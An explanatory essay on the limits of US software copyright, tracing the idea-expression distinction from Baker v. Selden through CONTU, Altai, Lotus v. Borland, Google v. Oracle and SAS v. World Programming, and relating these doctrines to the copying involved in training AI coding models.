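# Software copyright's limits on protecting ideas and functions, and what they mean for training AI on code

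## What does copyright protect in a computer program, and why does it leave methods free?

Copyright gives the author of a book, song, film or computer program exclusive rights in the work. It protects the way the author expressed an idea and leaves the idea free for anyone to use. Anyone may cook from a cookery book, or read a history of Rome and write another from the same facts. Lawyers call this the idea-expression distinction. It seldom causes trouble with novels, because people only read them. A program is also a text that programmers write and read, but the same words make a machine carry out a method. American courts have argued since the early 1980s about where the copyright in those words ends and the public's freedom to use the method begins.

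Companies that train AI models on large collections of code copy whole files, which mix material that copyright covers with material that it doesn't. So the limits on software copyright cannot make training lawful on their own. They matter at two points in a lawsuit, when a court decides whether the defendant copied anything that copyright covers and when it decides whether the copying was fair.

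### What programmers write and what computers run

A processor, the part of a computer that runs programs, reads numbers from memory and carries out the instructions those numbers stand for. The legal scholar Charles Duan (2026), in *What Is Copyrightable in Software?*, explains this with a program that adds up someone's income for a tax return. Suppose memory slot 3 holds wages, slot 4 holds interest on savings, and the total should go into slot 5. On one simple processor design, 128 means "add", and the whole program is `128 5 3 4`.

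A long string of such numbers is object code. People can read it, with patience, but hardly anyone wants to write it. Programmers write in languages such as C, Java or Python instead, where the same step looks like this:

`income = wages + interest;`

Text like this is source code. A program called a compiler translates it into object code and chooses the memory slots. The words "wages" and "interest" don't affect how the program runs. The line `x = y + z;` would compile to the same instructions, but it would be harder for a colleague to read. Source files also contain comments, which are notes in ordinary language that the compiler skips.

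Programmers also group instructions under a name, so that a single line such as `compute_income(50000, 320)` runs the whole calculation. Whoever uses the group needs to know only its name and what numbers to give it, not the instructions inside. This lets one program use another that a stranger wrote, perhaps in another language and on a computer far away. It also means that the name itself has a function, because changing it would break every program that relies on it.

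A coding model is an AI model that writes or edits programs. Its developers train it on other people's source code, often collected from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. Duan cites figures published in 2021 by Mark Chen and colleagues, who took 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public software repositories to train an early OpenAI model. Software splits each file into tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, it receives part of a file and computes a probability for every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that the programmer actually wrote more probable. After a very large number of these steps, the model can continue code that was in none of its training files. Developers usually go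 on to train it on requests paired with good answers, and on programming tasks where software runs the model's attempt and rewards it for passing tests. When a user asks for a program, the model produces one token at a time, adding each to the text so far, without looking anything up. For some passages, though, the most probable continuation is the original text or something close to it, which researchers call memorisation. Copying can therefore happen in the training set, in the model and in the output, and each raises its own legal question.

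### What a copyright owner can claim

Section 102(a) of Title 17 of the U.S. Code protects "original works of authorship" once they are fixed in a tangible form, and saving a file is enough. The owner then has the exclusive right to copy the work, adapt it, distribute copies of it, and perform or display it in public. For software, the rights to copy, adapt and distribute matter most, and training directly involves the right to copy.

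Copyright protects only original work, and although the bar for originality is low, some work fails to meet it. The leading case is *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1991. Rural, a phone company in Kansas, published its subscribers' names, towns and numbers in alphabetical order. Feist, which published directories for a wider area, copied listings from Rural's directory, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The Court still ruled for Feist. It held that a work is original if the author made it independently and with at least a little creativity, that hard work doesn't count as creativity, and that an alphabetical list of subscribers had none. Most programs are original as wholes, but much of what they contain is not.

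*Feist* is also where courts find the two things that a plaintiff must prove: that she owns a valid copyright, and that the defendant copied elements of the work that are original. A programmer who shows only that someone copied from her program has proved half of the second point. She must also show that what the defendant took was her expression. (How close the copy has to be depends on how many expressive choices the work contains, which is why lawyers speak of thin and thick protection.)

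A defendant who copied protected expression may still win by showing fair use. Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, the court weighs the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work copied, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. No single factor is decisive, and courts judge each case on its facts. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google's copying from the Java programming platform was fair use. The Court assumed, without deciding, that copyright covered the material Google copied.

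The most important limit on software copyright is section 102(b), under which copyright in a work never extends to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". This excludes a method "regardless of the form in which it is described, explained, illustrated, or embodied". The word "embodied" matters for software because a program can embody a method as well as describe one.

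Congress enacted these words in 1976, but the committee that drafted them regarded them as a restatement of existing law. According to the House report, reprinted in the U.S. Code's notes to the section, the provision was not meant to enlarge or contract the scope of copyright. The existing law went back to a dispute between two county officials in Ohio.

### Baker v. Selden

Charles Selden was chief accountant to the treasurer of Hamilton County. In ordinary double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk recorded every transaction twice, once in a journal for the particular account and once in a general ledger. Selden devised a new and rather clever arrangement of columns that needed only one entry and showed a whole day's, week's or month's business on a single page or two facing pages. Duan points out that some later judges were wrong to think Selden tried to own double-entry bookkeeping itself, which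 Italians had been using since the thirteenth century.

Selden tried to make money from the system in two ways, as the legal historian Oren Bracha recounts in *Commentary on Baker v. Selden* (2008). He published six short books, each with an essay explaining the system and a set of blank forms showing how to use it. He also tried to license the system to governments and companies for substantial fees, and applied for a patent on it. The Patent Office never issued one. No record of its reasons survives, though Bracha thinks the examiners probably saw a way of ruling paper as the wrong sort of thing to patent. Other counties tried the system briefly and dropped it, and Selden went into debt.

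In 1867 W.C.M. Baker, the auditor of another Ohio county, published forms that used much the same system as Selden's but arranged the columns differently and had different headings. They improved on Selden's in some ways, such as allowing interim balances, and cost much less. By the autumn of 1871 Baker had dealings with more than 40 counties. Selden had died that July, leaving his debts and copyrights to his widow, Elizabeth, who sued Baker. The evidence that Baker had taken the system from Selden was strong, and in January 1875 the trial court ruled for her and ordered Baker to stop selling his book.

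Baker appealed, and in January 1880 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Baker v. Selden*. Justice Joseph Bradley, writing for the Court, reasoned that if Selden owned the system, Baker had infringed however much their columns differed. But if anyone could use the system, it was hard to see what Baker had done wrong, because he had not reprinted Selden's explanations. The case therefore depended on whether copyrighting a book that explained a bookkeeping system could give someone the exclusive right to the system itself.

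Bradley answered with examples of other kinds of books. If a doctor writes a treatise on medicines, the copyright stops others from printing the treatise but not from making the medicines. The same goes for books about ploughs, watches, churns or perspective drawing. In each case the copyright covers the book but not what the opinion calls the "art", a word that in 1880 meant a practical skill or trade.

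Bradley drew the line there because inventors already had their own body of law. Someone who wants to control a useful method must apply for a patent, and an examiner checks whether the method is new. A book gets copyright without any such check, whether or not anything in it is new. Bradley wrote that letting an author own a method through copyright, when no official had examined its novelty, would be "a surprise and a fraud upon the public". He also reasoned that people publish technical books so that others can use the knowledge, which nobody could do if every use counted as piracy of the book.

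A book about medicines is easy to tell apart from the medicines, but Selden's forms were paper both in his book and in the treasurer's office, and the lines that illustrated his system were the lines the bookkeeper used. Bradley thought this overlap made the widow's claim seem plausible, but that the principle was the same as in the other examples. If nobody can practise an art without using the diagrams that illustrate it, or similar ones, the public may use those diagrams to practise it. Copying the same illustrations into a rival textbook would still infringe, as would copying decorative pictures, which are only meant to be looked at. The Court concluded that blank account-books "are not the subject of copyright".

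Why the forms were free is still in dispute, and the answer matters for code. One reading is that they were free because nobody could use Selden's system without Selden's lines. Some of Bradley's sentences support this, and Elizabeth Selden's own lawyers had argued that the system could not be used without substantially the same lines and headings. But the facts fit this reading badly, because Baker's forms served the same purpose with different columns and headings. Duan adds that manuals from 1823 and 1847 had already printed quite different accounting forms, so people could keep books without using anything resembling Selden's. He concludes that a feature can be a method of operation even if its designer chose it creatively from many alternatives.

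This seems the better reading. Baker's forms had rearranged columns, but the Court described them as arranged on substantially the same system, so they count as alternatives even if an alternative must carry out the same system. The old manuals are weaker evidence on that test, because a manual from 1823 may not show another way of doing what Selden did. The holding also reaches beyond forms like Baker's, since it denies Selden any exclusive right to account-books ruled and arranged just as he had designed them.

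Duan also concludes, contrary to some commentators, that *Baker* lets people copy the material that carries out a method, as well as use the method. Selden's widow complained that Baker printed forms so that others could keep accounts her husband's way, not that he kept his own accounts that way. If the Court had meant to allow only use of the method, she should have won. For software, this means that people may copy a method of operation from one program into another, not only run it.

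Leaving methods to patent law does not guarantee them a patent, though. Selden had applied for one without success, and Baker's lawyers conceded in a supplemental brief that forms of this kind seemed to fall outside both patent and copyright law. As Bracha reports, they suggested that Congress could pass a new statute to fill the gap. The Supreme Court did not need to decide whether Selden could have patented his art. He had not patented it, so it was free for anyone to use.

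### How programs came under copyright

Much of the lawyers' argument in *Baker*, as Bracha notes, had been about whether ruled forms counted as a "book" under the statute, and Bradley's opinion shifted attention to the method. Programs first brought back the question of what counted as a "book". The Copyright Office began registering programs as "books" in 1964, on conditions that the website Digital Law Online reproduces. The selecting, arranging and writing had to amount to original authorship, the owner had to have published copies with a copyright notice, and the copies sent to the Office had to include a version that people could read, if necessary a printout made for the purpose. In a circular of January 1965, which Duan quotes, the Office admitted to doubts about whether a program was the "writing" of an author at all and said that it resolved them in favour of registration.

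Congress was rewriting the whole copyright statute in those years and chose not to decide the question. The 1976 Act contained a section 117 that froze the law on computer uses as it stood, giving owners neither more nor fewer rights than before. Yet the House report on the Act counts programs as literary works to the extent that they contain a programmer's expression of ideas "as distinguished from the ideas themselves". Some people had worried that copyright in programs would give programmers control of the methods they used, and the committee replied that section 102(b) was there partly to prevent this. The committee wrote that copyright covers "the expression adopted by the programmer" but not "the actual processes or methods" in the program, though it gave no example of either.

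The decision went to the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), which Congress had set up in 1974. It heard more than 100 witnesses and reported on 31 July 1978. CONTU's *Foundation for the Recommendations* argued for protection on economic grounds. Nobody needed to protect the brass wheel of a music box, because copying the wheel cost about as much as making it. Magnetic tape is cheap to copy whether it holds Chopin or a payroll program, but the program is expensive to write. The commissioners thought that without protection, people would write and distribute programs only if the first buyer paid the whole cost, if a government or foundation paid, or if the author didn't care about money. They agreed unanimously that programs needed some legal protection, but disagreed about whether it should be copyright.

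The novelist John Hersey, in *Dissent of Commissioner Hersey*, argued that copyright should not cover finished programs. He accepted it for the early stages of a program, such as the description, flow charts and source code, because people wrote those for other people to read. But he called the finished program "a machine-control element, a mechanical device" and compared it to a cam, the shaped piece of metal that guides a drill. An engineer can write out a cam's instructions in words (advance quickly while the hole is shallow, pull back to clear the chips, go slower as it deepens, stop), and a program could hold the same instructions, yet nobody would call the cam a literary work. Printed instructions tell someone how to do a job, whereas the program does the job itself. Copyright in finished programs, Hersey wrote, would for the first time cover a means of communicating with machines.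 He thought that section 102(b) and *Baker* ruled it out. He also thought it unnecessary, since the commission's hearings had not turned up one case of software theft that other laws could not deal with.

The majority had compared programs with sound recordings, which also drive a machine. Hersey answered that a record player plays the music the composer wrote, whereas the words of a program are used up in the machine's work and nobody hears or sees them. This troubled Melville Nimmer, the commission's vice chairman, who wrote the standard treatise on copyright. He did not dissent, but in a concurrence that Digital Law Online also reproduces he called it a "most important distinction". The majority also replied that a skilled person can read a program. Hersey said that this was true in the sense that a repairman can read the circuits of a television set.

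Hersey lost, but his case on object code still looks stronger than the reply to it. He and the majority hardly differed on source code. The files developers use to train coding models are overwhelmingly source code, with comments and readable names, and Hersey himself considered such writing fit for copyright.

In CONTU's *Recommendations for Statutory Change*, the majority proposed few changes. It asked Congress to repeal the old section 117, define a computer program as "a set of statements or instructions" used in a computer "to bring about a certain result", and add a new section 117. The new section would let anyone in rightful possession of a program copy it where that was an essential step in running it, and keep a backup. This permission was necessary because, in the commission's view, placing a work in a computer makes a copy of it. The same premise counts against AI developers,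 because they must load a file into a computer to train on it.

Arthur Levine, the commission's former executive director, urged Congress to adopt its plan. The first item in *Testimony of Arthur J. Levine Before the House of Representatives* is an amendment to make explicit that copyright can protect programs to the extent that they embody an author's original creation. Congress passed the recommendations in 1980 with almost no debate, changing little except that the new section 117 benefits the "owner" of a copy instead of its "rightful possessor". The law does not explicitly state that copyright covers programs. Readers have to infer this from its definition of a computer program and from its exception for running one, which would be pointless if copyright didn't cover programs. As Duan recounts, courts almost always drew this inference, and they have extended copyright to both source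 code and object code.

The commission declined to draw the line between expression and method. It wrote that any attempt to do so in 1978 "would be futile", and it left the job to the federal judges.

### Three statements that do not fit together

Duan sets out the puzzle that judges faced as three propositions: copyright covers computer code, copyright does not cover methods of operation, and computer code is a method of operating a computer. Any two of these can be true together, but all three contradict each other. If code is only a method, then in 1980 Congress either repealed part of section 102(b) without saying so or gave programmers a copyright that protects nothing.

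Duan resolves the conflict by arguing that code is more than a method. In the tax program, the instruction to add slot 3 to slot 4 operates the machine, but the choice of the word "wages" does not. He would base copyright in software on elements like that word, including comments, spacing and the order in which a programmer sets out certain parts of a file. This approach respects both halves of the statute, but it would leave the owner of a program with much less protection than the software industry believes it has, because the parts that took the most thought are usually the parts that make the program work. Courts have mostly relaxed one rule or the other instead, and the federal appeals courts still disagree about which.

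Two older doctrines dispose of the easier cases, whichever side one takes. The first is merger. Where there are only one or a few ways to express an idea, copyright covers none of them, since otherwise the first few authors to write them down would own the idea. CONTU's version for software was that instructions are free to copy when they are "the only and essential means of accomplishing a given task". Take the test for whether a whole number is even, in Python:

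`if n % 2 == 0:`

The line `if n % 2 == 0:` checks whether `n` is even, using the percent sign to get the remainder after division by two. A programmer could write `if not n % 2:` instead, and might think of a couple of other versions. Because there are so few ways to write this check, anyone may use the line, including someone who copied it from another person's file.

Scènes à faire, French for scenes that have to be done, began as a doctrine about plays and novels. A Western has a saloon in it, and the author of one Western can't sue the next over the saloon. In software the stock scenes come from technical standards, from the machine and from habits that all programmers share. When a browser asks for a page that doesn't exist, the web's published standard calls for the number 404 in reply, and so a great many web programs contain some version of this line:

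`return "Not found", 404`

The number is free under the scènes à faire doctrine because browsers would not have recognized any other, which left the programmer no real choice. Merger does not explain why it is free, because the programmer could still have written a different number. Duan jokingly calls the obligatory explanation of how computers work a scène à faire of articles about software copyright.

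Neither doctrine covers the case that divides the courts, a long, purely functional routine that its author could have written in many different ways. If *Baker* is read to deny protection only to what is necessary for using a method, the alternatives are the reason to protect the routine. On Duan's reading, the alternatives are irrelevant, just as it was irrelevant in *Baker* that Baker had used different columns.

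## How do courts separate expression from function in code?

The federal courts of appeals have given several conflicting answers to this question. Each regional court, or circuit, binds only the trial courts in its own region, so the same program may have more protection in Philadelphia than in Boston. The earliest cases were about wholesale copying, and the rules grew more elaborate as defendants copied less of a program's text.

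### Copying the instructions themselves

In the early 1980s Franklin Computer sold a personal computer called the ACE 100, which it had designed to run software written for the far more popular Apple II. That software relied on Apple's operating system, the set of programs that manage a computer's internal work and let other programs run on it, so Franklin copied 14 of Apple's operating system programs. Franklin did not deny the copying, and one program on its disk still contained the name of James Huston, the Apple programmer who had put it there. Apple estimated that the programs had taken 46 man-months and cost more than $740,000 to write. When Apple sued, the trial judge declined to halt Franklin's sales during the lawsuit because he doubted that copyright covered programs of this kind.

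On Apple's appeal, the Third Circuit reversed the trial judge, who had doubted, among other things, whether copyright covers object code (*Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corp.*, 1983). The court relied on the definition of a program that Congress had taken from CONTU, which covers instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer. Object code is the only kind of instruction a computer uses directly, so the court held that copyright covers it, even on a chip inside the machine and even if its author never meant anyone to read it.

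Franklin's main defence was that an operating system is a process, system or method of operation, so section 102(b) prevented Apple from owning one through copyright. The court replied that Apple claimed only the instructions, not the method they make the computer carry out. It saw no difference between Apple's code and a manual for starting a complicated machine, whose author owns the text but not the procedure.

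That overlooks the difference Hersey drew in his CONTU dissent between telling someone how to do a job and doing it. The court admitted that a literal reading of *Baker* could support Franklin, but thought the Supreme Court had rejected that reading in *Mazer v. Stein* (1954). *Mazer* was about statuettes of dancers that a company sold as lamp bases, and the Supreme Court held that a work of art does not lose its copyright when someone puts it to industrial use. This seems a poor precedent for operating systems, because Apple's instructions performed the operating system's functions, while the shape of a statuette does nothing to light the lamp.

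The court also offered a test under which copyright covers Apple's program if other people could write one that performs the same function, because Apple's program is then one expression of an idea. Franklin answered that there were few ways to write an operating system that would run all the existing Apple software. Its engineer David McWherter spent 30 to 40 hours studying whether Franklin could write its own version of one program. He concluded that it could not, because other companies' software jumped into Apple's program at too many fixed points. He had never tried to write one, though, and he conceded that Franklin could probably have rewritten some of Apple's other programs. The court rejected Franklin's argument, calling compatibility "a commercial and competitive objective" that had no bearing on whether idea and expression had merged.

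The result under this test depends on how a judge describes the idea. The court gave the example of a program whose idea is to translate source code into object code, and such a program can be written in many ways. If the idea is instead to run the software that people have already bought for the Apple II, there may be very few ways to write the program. The court chose the broad description without giving much of a reason. It sent the case back because the trial judge had made no findings about alternatives.

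### Protecting the structure

Franklin had copied Apple's text. Three years later, the same court, the Third Circuit, decided *Whelan Associates Inc. v. Jaslow Dental Laboratory, Inc., et al* (1986), in which the plaintiff did not allege that the disputed program contained any of her source or object code. Rand Jaslow, whose family company in Pennsylvania made dental prosthetics, tried to write a program to keep the company's records, failed, and hired a software firm. Elaine Whelan, one of the firm's owners, interviewed people at Jaslow's laboratory and several others, and wrote a program called Dentalab for an IBM computer. She later set up her own company, which took over the program, and Jaslow's company sold it for her on commission.

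In 1982 Jaslow realised that many smaller laboratories had computers that could not run the language Whelan had used, so he started writing his own version, Dentcom, in BASIC, which they could run. Whelan's company sued. Its expert, Thomas Moore, testified that most of the two programs' file structures and screen displays were virtually identical, and that five important subroutines, including invoicing and the end-of-month procedure, worked in almost the same way. The defence expert, Stephen Ness, compared the code and found real differences in style, structure and algorithms, though he conceded in his written report that the programs had "overall structural similarities".

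The court ruled for Whelan. It reasoned that the purpose of a useful work is its idea, and that "everything that is not necessary to that purpose or function" is expression. Dentalab's purpose was to help run a dental laboratory. Other companies sold programs that did this with different structures, so Whelan's structure was not necessary and copyright covered it. The court thought this would reward the work of designing a program, since coding was a small part of the job (one book put it at 20% of development cost) and Whelan had spent a tremendous amount of time working out how the parts should fit together.

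The ruling addressed a reasonable worry. Copyright in a novel would be worth little if a rival could take the whole plot and escape by changing the words, and translating a program into another language changes all of them. But the rule gives the first author broad protection. Almost nothing in a program is necessary to running a dental laboratory, so the rule treats almost everything in it as expression, including the arrangement of subroutines, which the court itself had said largely determines a program's efficiency.

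The rule is also hard to reconcile with *Baker*, from which the court claimed to derive it. County officials could keep their books without Selden's columns, so under *Whelan*'s reasoning Selden's widow should have won. Jaslow made a narrower version of this point, arguing that a program's files are like blank forms. The court answered that copyright can protect blank forms if their arrangement conveys information. Selden's forms, which showed the clerk what to write and where, would seem to meet that standard too.

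### Abstraction, filtration, comparison

The test that most courts now start from comes from a dispute over stolen code between Computer Associates and Altai. Computer Associates sold CA-SCHEDULER, a program that controlled which jobs IBM mainframes ran and when. One component, ADAPTER, acted as a translator so that the rest of the program could run on any of three operating systems. Altai, which sold a rival scheduler, hired a Computer Associates programmer named Claude Arney. He brought ADAPTER's source code with him, in breach of his employment agreements, and used it to write a similar component called OSCAR. About 30% of OSCAR came from ADAPTER.

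Altai apparently learned of this only when Computer Associates sued in 1988. Altai then locked away Arney's copy, kept him out of the project, and had eight programmers who had never worked on OSCAR spend about six months rewriting the copied parts, using a description of the operating system's services. Altai accepted that the old OSCAR infringed and did not contest $364,444 in damages. Computer Associates argued that the new version also infringed because its structure was still too similar to ADAPTER's.

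In *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and its neighbours, agreed that copyright can protect a program's structure but rejected *Whelan*'s rule. A program consists of subroutines, each with its own purpose, so it contains many ideas rather than one. The *Whelan* court had also wanted to reward programmers for their most valuable efforts, a reason that *Feist* had since ruled out. The Second Circuit replaced the rule with a three-step test, which an invented example will illustrate.

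Suppose a programmer writes a program that sends letters to people whose library books are late, and makes it write them in verse:

```
loans = read_loans("loans.csv")
members = index_by_card(read_members("members.csv"))

for loan in loans:
    if loan.days_late > 0 and valid_card(loan.card):
        member = members[loan.card]
        rhyme = opening_line(loan.title)
        rhyme = fine_line(loan.days_late, rhyme)
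        closing_line(member.name, rhyme)
```

The program reads a file of loans and a file of members. For each late book, it checks that the card number is valid, finds the member, and prints three lines of verse. The routines for the first two lines each pass on a word for the next line to rhyme with. A competitor then writes a program in another language with a very similar design but none of the same text, and the original programmer sues.

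In the **abstraction** step, the court breaks the program's design into levels, starting with the code and working upwards. The individual instructions are the lowest level. The routines and the information they pass to one another come next (`fine_line` needs a number of days and a rhyme). The general plan of reading, checking, looking up and writing is above them, and the purpose of sending letters about late books is at the top. The program does not determine the number of levels. In *Altai* the trial judge used five: object code, source code, parameter lists (the information routines exchange), the services the program needs from the operating system, and the general outline.

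In the **filtration** step, the court removes from each level whatever copyright does not cover. It first removes ideas, including the program's purpose at the top level and the general notion of a rhyming reminder. It then applies three more filters.

The efficiency filter would remove `index_by_card`, which builds a table that lets the program go straight to a member's record, as a reader uses the index of a book. Without the table, the program would have to read through the whole membership list for every late book. With 2,000 late books and 50,000 members, that could mean 100 million comparisons. Other designs exist in theory, but a sensible programmer has only one or two to choose from, and the court applied the merger doctrine to choices like this. It added that programmers who want speed will often arrive at the same design independently, so similarity is weak evidence of copying.

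The next step is to exclude elements dictated by external constraints. If the library's lending system produces `loans.csv` and always puts the card number first, then the title, then the number of days, any program that reads the file has to take them in that order. The court listed five such constraints: the machine's specifications, compatibility with other programs, manufacturers' design standards, the demands of the industry the program serves, and widely accepted programming practices. Compatibility, which the judges in *Apple v. Franklin* had dismissed as a business aim, became a reason to exclude material from copyright protection.

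The last filter removes public-domain material. Suppose the programmer took `valid_card`, which catches mistyped card numbers, from a collection whose author had given up all rights in it. Others can still copy that function freely, even from her program. Most open-source code is not in the public domain, because its authors keep their copyright and license it. But a plaintiff usually cannot sue over parts that somebody else wrote and still owns.

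The three verse routines survive, along with their order and the way they pass along a rhyme. They save no time, no outside system requires them, and the programmer did not borrow them. The court called whatever remains at this stage the "golden nugget".

**Comparison.** The court asks whether the competitor copied any of the nugget, and how much that part matters to the plaintiff's program as a whole. A competitor whose letters are in plain prose has not infringed, even if everything else matches. If its program has the same three routines passing rhymes in the same order, the result depends on their importance. They might be too minor to count in a system that runs an entire library, but they probably would count in a product that people buy for the comic letters. Under *Whelan*, even copying the index would have counted against the competitor. The index would be expression, because a program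 can send letters about late books without one.

The steps left almost nothing of the rewritten OSCAR. Virtually none of its lines matched ADAPTER's. A few parameter lists and macros (single instructions that set off a series of others) resembled protected parts of ADAPTER, but they were too minor to matter. The operating system determined the list of services, and the overall plan was so simple and obvious that the trial judge gave it no weight. Altai won on copyright, although the Second Circuit sent a trade secrets claim back to the lower court. The Second Circuit also said that courts should filter the plaintiff's program, not the defendant's as the trial judge had done, because otherwise copying a small but vital part could look trivial.

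The test has remained influential partly because it gives judges and expert witnesses definite steps to follow. Its weakness is that it specifies in detail which parts of a program to exclude from protection but gives little guidance on which to protect. The judges admitted that the limits of protection for structure were "not completely clear", expected copyright to be a fairly weak barrier, and suggested that Congress revisit the subject. Soon after the decision, Butler (1992) complained in *Pragmatism in Software Copyright* that it "fails to establish a coherent doctrine" and plays down the underlying tension.

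*Answering Question One in Google v. Oracle*, by Clifford, Khatib and colleagues, argues that the court's efficiency filter does not match the way people write programs, and that "efficiency" has several meanings. In the library program, for example, an index saves time but takes up memory, so a programmer short of memory might leave it out. Either design could be called efficient.

They also collected homework from 23 graduate students, all experienced programmers, who had each solved two bioinformatics problems. The easier one was to count the positions at which two strings of letters differ, and the harder one was to rebuild a string from short fragments. Research assistants counted how often each program used seven basic control statements, such as IF and FOR, and treated two programs as alike if all the counts matched. The 23 answers to the easier problem fell into 11 patterns, and the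 answers to the harder one into 20.

So even easy problems have many correct solutions, which is evidence against the view that merger removes most code. The study is weaker evidence against the efficiency filter, which concerns how far the choices narrow when speed matters. The students' programs only had to be correct and run in under five minutes. The scale also ignored variable names and counted loops and conditions, which help determine what the computer does. On Duan's reading of *Baker*, differences in these are differences in method. Clifford and colleagues had also filed a brief supporting Oracle in the Supreme Court, so they were not neutral.

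### Menus and macros

In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, objected that the *Altai* test begins in the wrong place. The case concerned Lotus 1-2-3, for years the leading spreadsheet program. Users chose from 469 commands, such as "Copy" and "Print", arranged in more than 50 menus and submenus. They could also combine commands into macros, small programs that carried out a series of steps. A company might have hundreds of these. Borland wanted such companies to switch to its own spreadsheet, so it reproduced the words and arrangement of the Lotus menus to keep their old macros working. It copied none of the underlying code.

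The court held that the menu hierarchy was a method of operation under section 102(b) because people used it to operate the program, and it compared the commands to the buttons on a video recorder. As Duan recounts, it accepted that Lotus's designers had made some expressive choices in naming the commands, but held that this made no difference because the names were essential to operating the program. It also declined to use the *Altai* test, which it called misleading in this case. A court that starts by abstracting and filtering assumes that the work contains something copyrightable, which was the question this court had to decide.

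Of the appeals rulings described here, this one is the closest to *Baker*, in which Selden's choices did not earn his forms protection either. Its reasoning is hard to limit, because a line of source code makes the computer act much as a menu command makes the spreadsheet act. The majority said that its ruling did not extend to the underlying code and took no position on whether copyright covered that code. Judge Michael Boudin, who agreed with the result, was more open about the problem. He wrote that section 102(b), read literally, "might easily seem to exclude most computer programs from protection". He was troubled that copyright in the menus would let Lotus hold on to users because they had put their own time into learning the menus and writing macros.

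Lotus took the case to the Supreme Court, which split four to four in January 1996, with one justice not taking part. The tie left the lower court's decision standing but set no national precedent, and the justices gave no reasons.

### The Java dispute

The facts of the next big case were remarkably similar, and the result was the opposite. Java is a programming language that Sun Microsystems developed and Oracle acquired when it bought Sun. With the language came a large collection of ready-made subroutines. One of them picks the larger of two whole numbers, and a programmer could write it like this:

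```
public static int max(int x, int y) {
    if (x > y) return x;
    else return y;
}
```

The top line is declaring code. It gives the subroutine's name and what a caller must supply, such as the two numbers in `Math.max(3, 8)`. The rest is implementing code, which carries out the task. Sun had sorted thousands of subroutines into classes, such as `Math`, and grouped the classes into packages.

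When Google built Android, its software for mobile phones, it wanted Java programmers to find it familiar. It wrote its own implementing code, but for 37 packages it used the same names, groupings and lists of inputs as Java, copying about 7,000 lines of declaring code. Oracle sued. In 2012 the trial judge, William Alsup, ruled that copyright did not cover the declarations. He treated the function that a declaration specifies as the idea, and the code that implements it as the expression. He also held that the whole scheme of names and groups was a method of operation.

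Oracle had also sued over patents, so the appeal went to the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from across the country. On the copyright questions, it had to apply the law of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. In 2014 it reversed Alsup's ruling. It refused to read section 102(b) as removing methods from a program's copyright, and held that the section must be read together with the general grant of copyright in original works. The court found that Sun had had "unlimited options" in selecting and arranging the lines that Google copied, and that its creative choices remained protected even though the lines also performed a function. The judges considered the options Sun had when it wrote the declarations. By the time Google copied them, millions of programmers knew `max` by that name and no other name would have worked, but the court thought this was a matter for fair use.

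The court's strongest argument was that all programs exist to perform some task, so if performing a task ruled out copyright, no program would have any, and Congress plainly meant programs to have some. This is a good reply to the view that function disqualifies everything, but Alsup had not gone that far. He had left room for copyright in implementing code, which is most of what programmers write. It also doesn't follow that creative choice is enough to protect a method, because it was not enough in *Baker*. Duan concludes that the court could reach its result only by bending section 102(b).

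### Who has to do the filtering

Since filtration can remove most of a program, the outcome of a case can depend heavily on which side must show what protected expression remains. That was the issue in *SAS Institute v. World Programming*, which the Federal Circuit decided in 2023. SAS Institute sells statistical software that customers control by writing programs in the SAS language. World Programming, a British company, wrote a rival product that could run the same programs. In this case, SAS alleged copying of its input formats, meaning the commands that users write, and its output designs, meaning the layout of the resulting tables and graphs. It did not allege copying of source code.

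The trial judge in Texas held a special hearing on whether copyright covered these things. SAS had registered its programs, so its copyrights were presumed valid. World Programming then produced evidence that much of the claimed material was unprotected, including open-source elements, facts, mathematical formulas and standard features of tables and graphs. The judge held that SAS then had to show which parts were still protected. SAS instead insisted that its many creative choices made the material protectable, and did not separate the protected parts from the unprotected ones. Its expert had not tried to either, and the judge excluded his testimony and dismissed the claim.

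The Federal Circuit affirmed by two votes to one, this time applying the law of the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas. The majority took the steps a court must complete before comparing two programs from *Engineering Dynamics* (1994), in which the Fifth Circuit had adopted a version of the *Altai* test. Judge Pauline Newman dissented. According to Duan, she thought *Engineering Dynamics* had no bearing on whether a work is copyrightable. She would have left filtration to the comparison stage instead of requiring the owner of a registered program to pass it first. The facts of *Engineering Dynamics* gave her some support, because the Fifth Circuit had refused to treat an engineering program's input formats and output reports as uncopyrightable facts.

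The majority's rule is practical in that the company that wrote a program is better placed than its rival to say which parts are original. But the burden is heavy, because a program may have millions of lines and no court has reliably described what the owner should look for. A programmer who sues over code that an AI model has reproduced would face the same burden in a court that follows the majority. Registering the files would get her started, but once the defendant had shown that much of the material was standard or functional, she would have to identify the parts that were not.

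### Four approaches to one contradiction

Duan sorts these decisions by how they deal with the conflict between copyright in programs and the exclusion of methods.

| Approach | How it deals with the conflict | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abrogation | Later law has cut back the exclusion of methods, at least for software | *Apple v. Franklin*; Justice Thomas's dissent in *Google v. Oracle* |
| Creative functionality | Copyright covers a method if its author made creative choices or had alternatives | *Whelan*; the Federal Circuit's 2014 ruling in *Oracle* |
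| Unidentified expression | A program contains both method and expression, and copyright covers the expression, whatever that is | CONTU's report; *Altai*; Alsup's ruling in *Oracle* |
| Infinitesimality | So little expression is left that only literal copying infringes | *Lotus*, with hints in *Altai* |

He treats creative functionality as a common variety of abrogation, and the Federal Circuit used both in 2014. Justice Clarence Thomas made the plainest case for abrogation in his 2021 dissent. He argued that the provisions protecting computer code prevail over section 102(b), which excludes methods, because they are specific and it is general. Section 102(b) would then prevent people only from owning the idea of using declaring code. This argument works only if the provisions conflict, and they conflict only if every part of a program is functional.

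In a 1994 manifesto, the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson and three co-authors argued that a program's value lies in its behaviour, that people rarely want it as a text, and that copyright was the wrong kind of law for protecting that behaviour. Her co-authors included Randall Davis, the computer scientist whom the trial judge in *Altai* had appointed as the court's expert, and Mitchell Kapor, who had founded Lotus.

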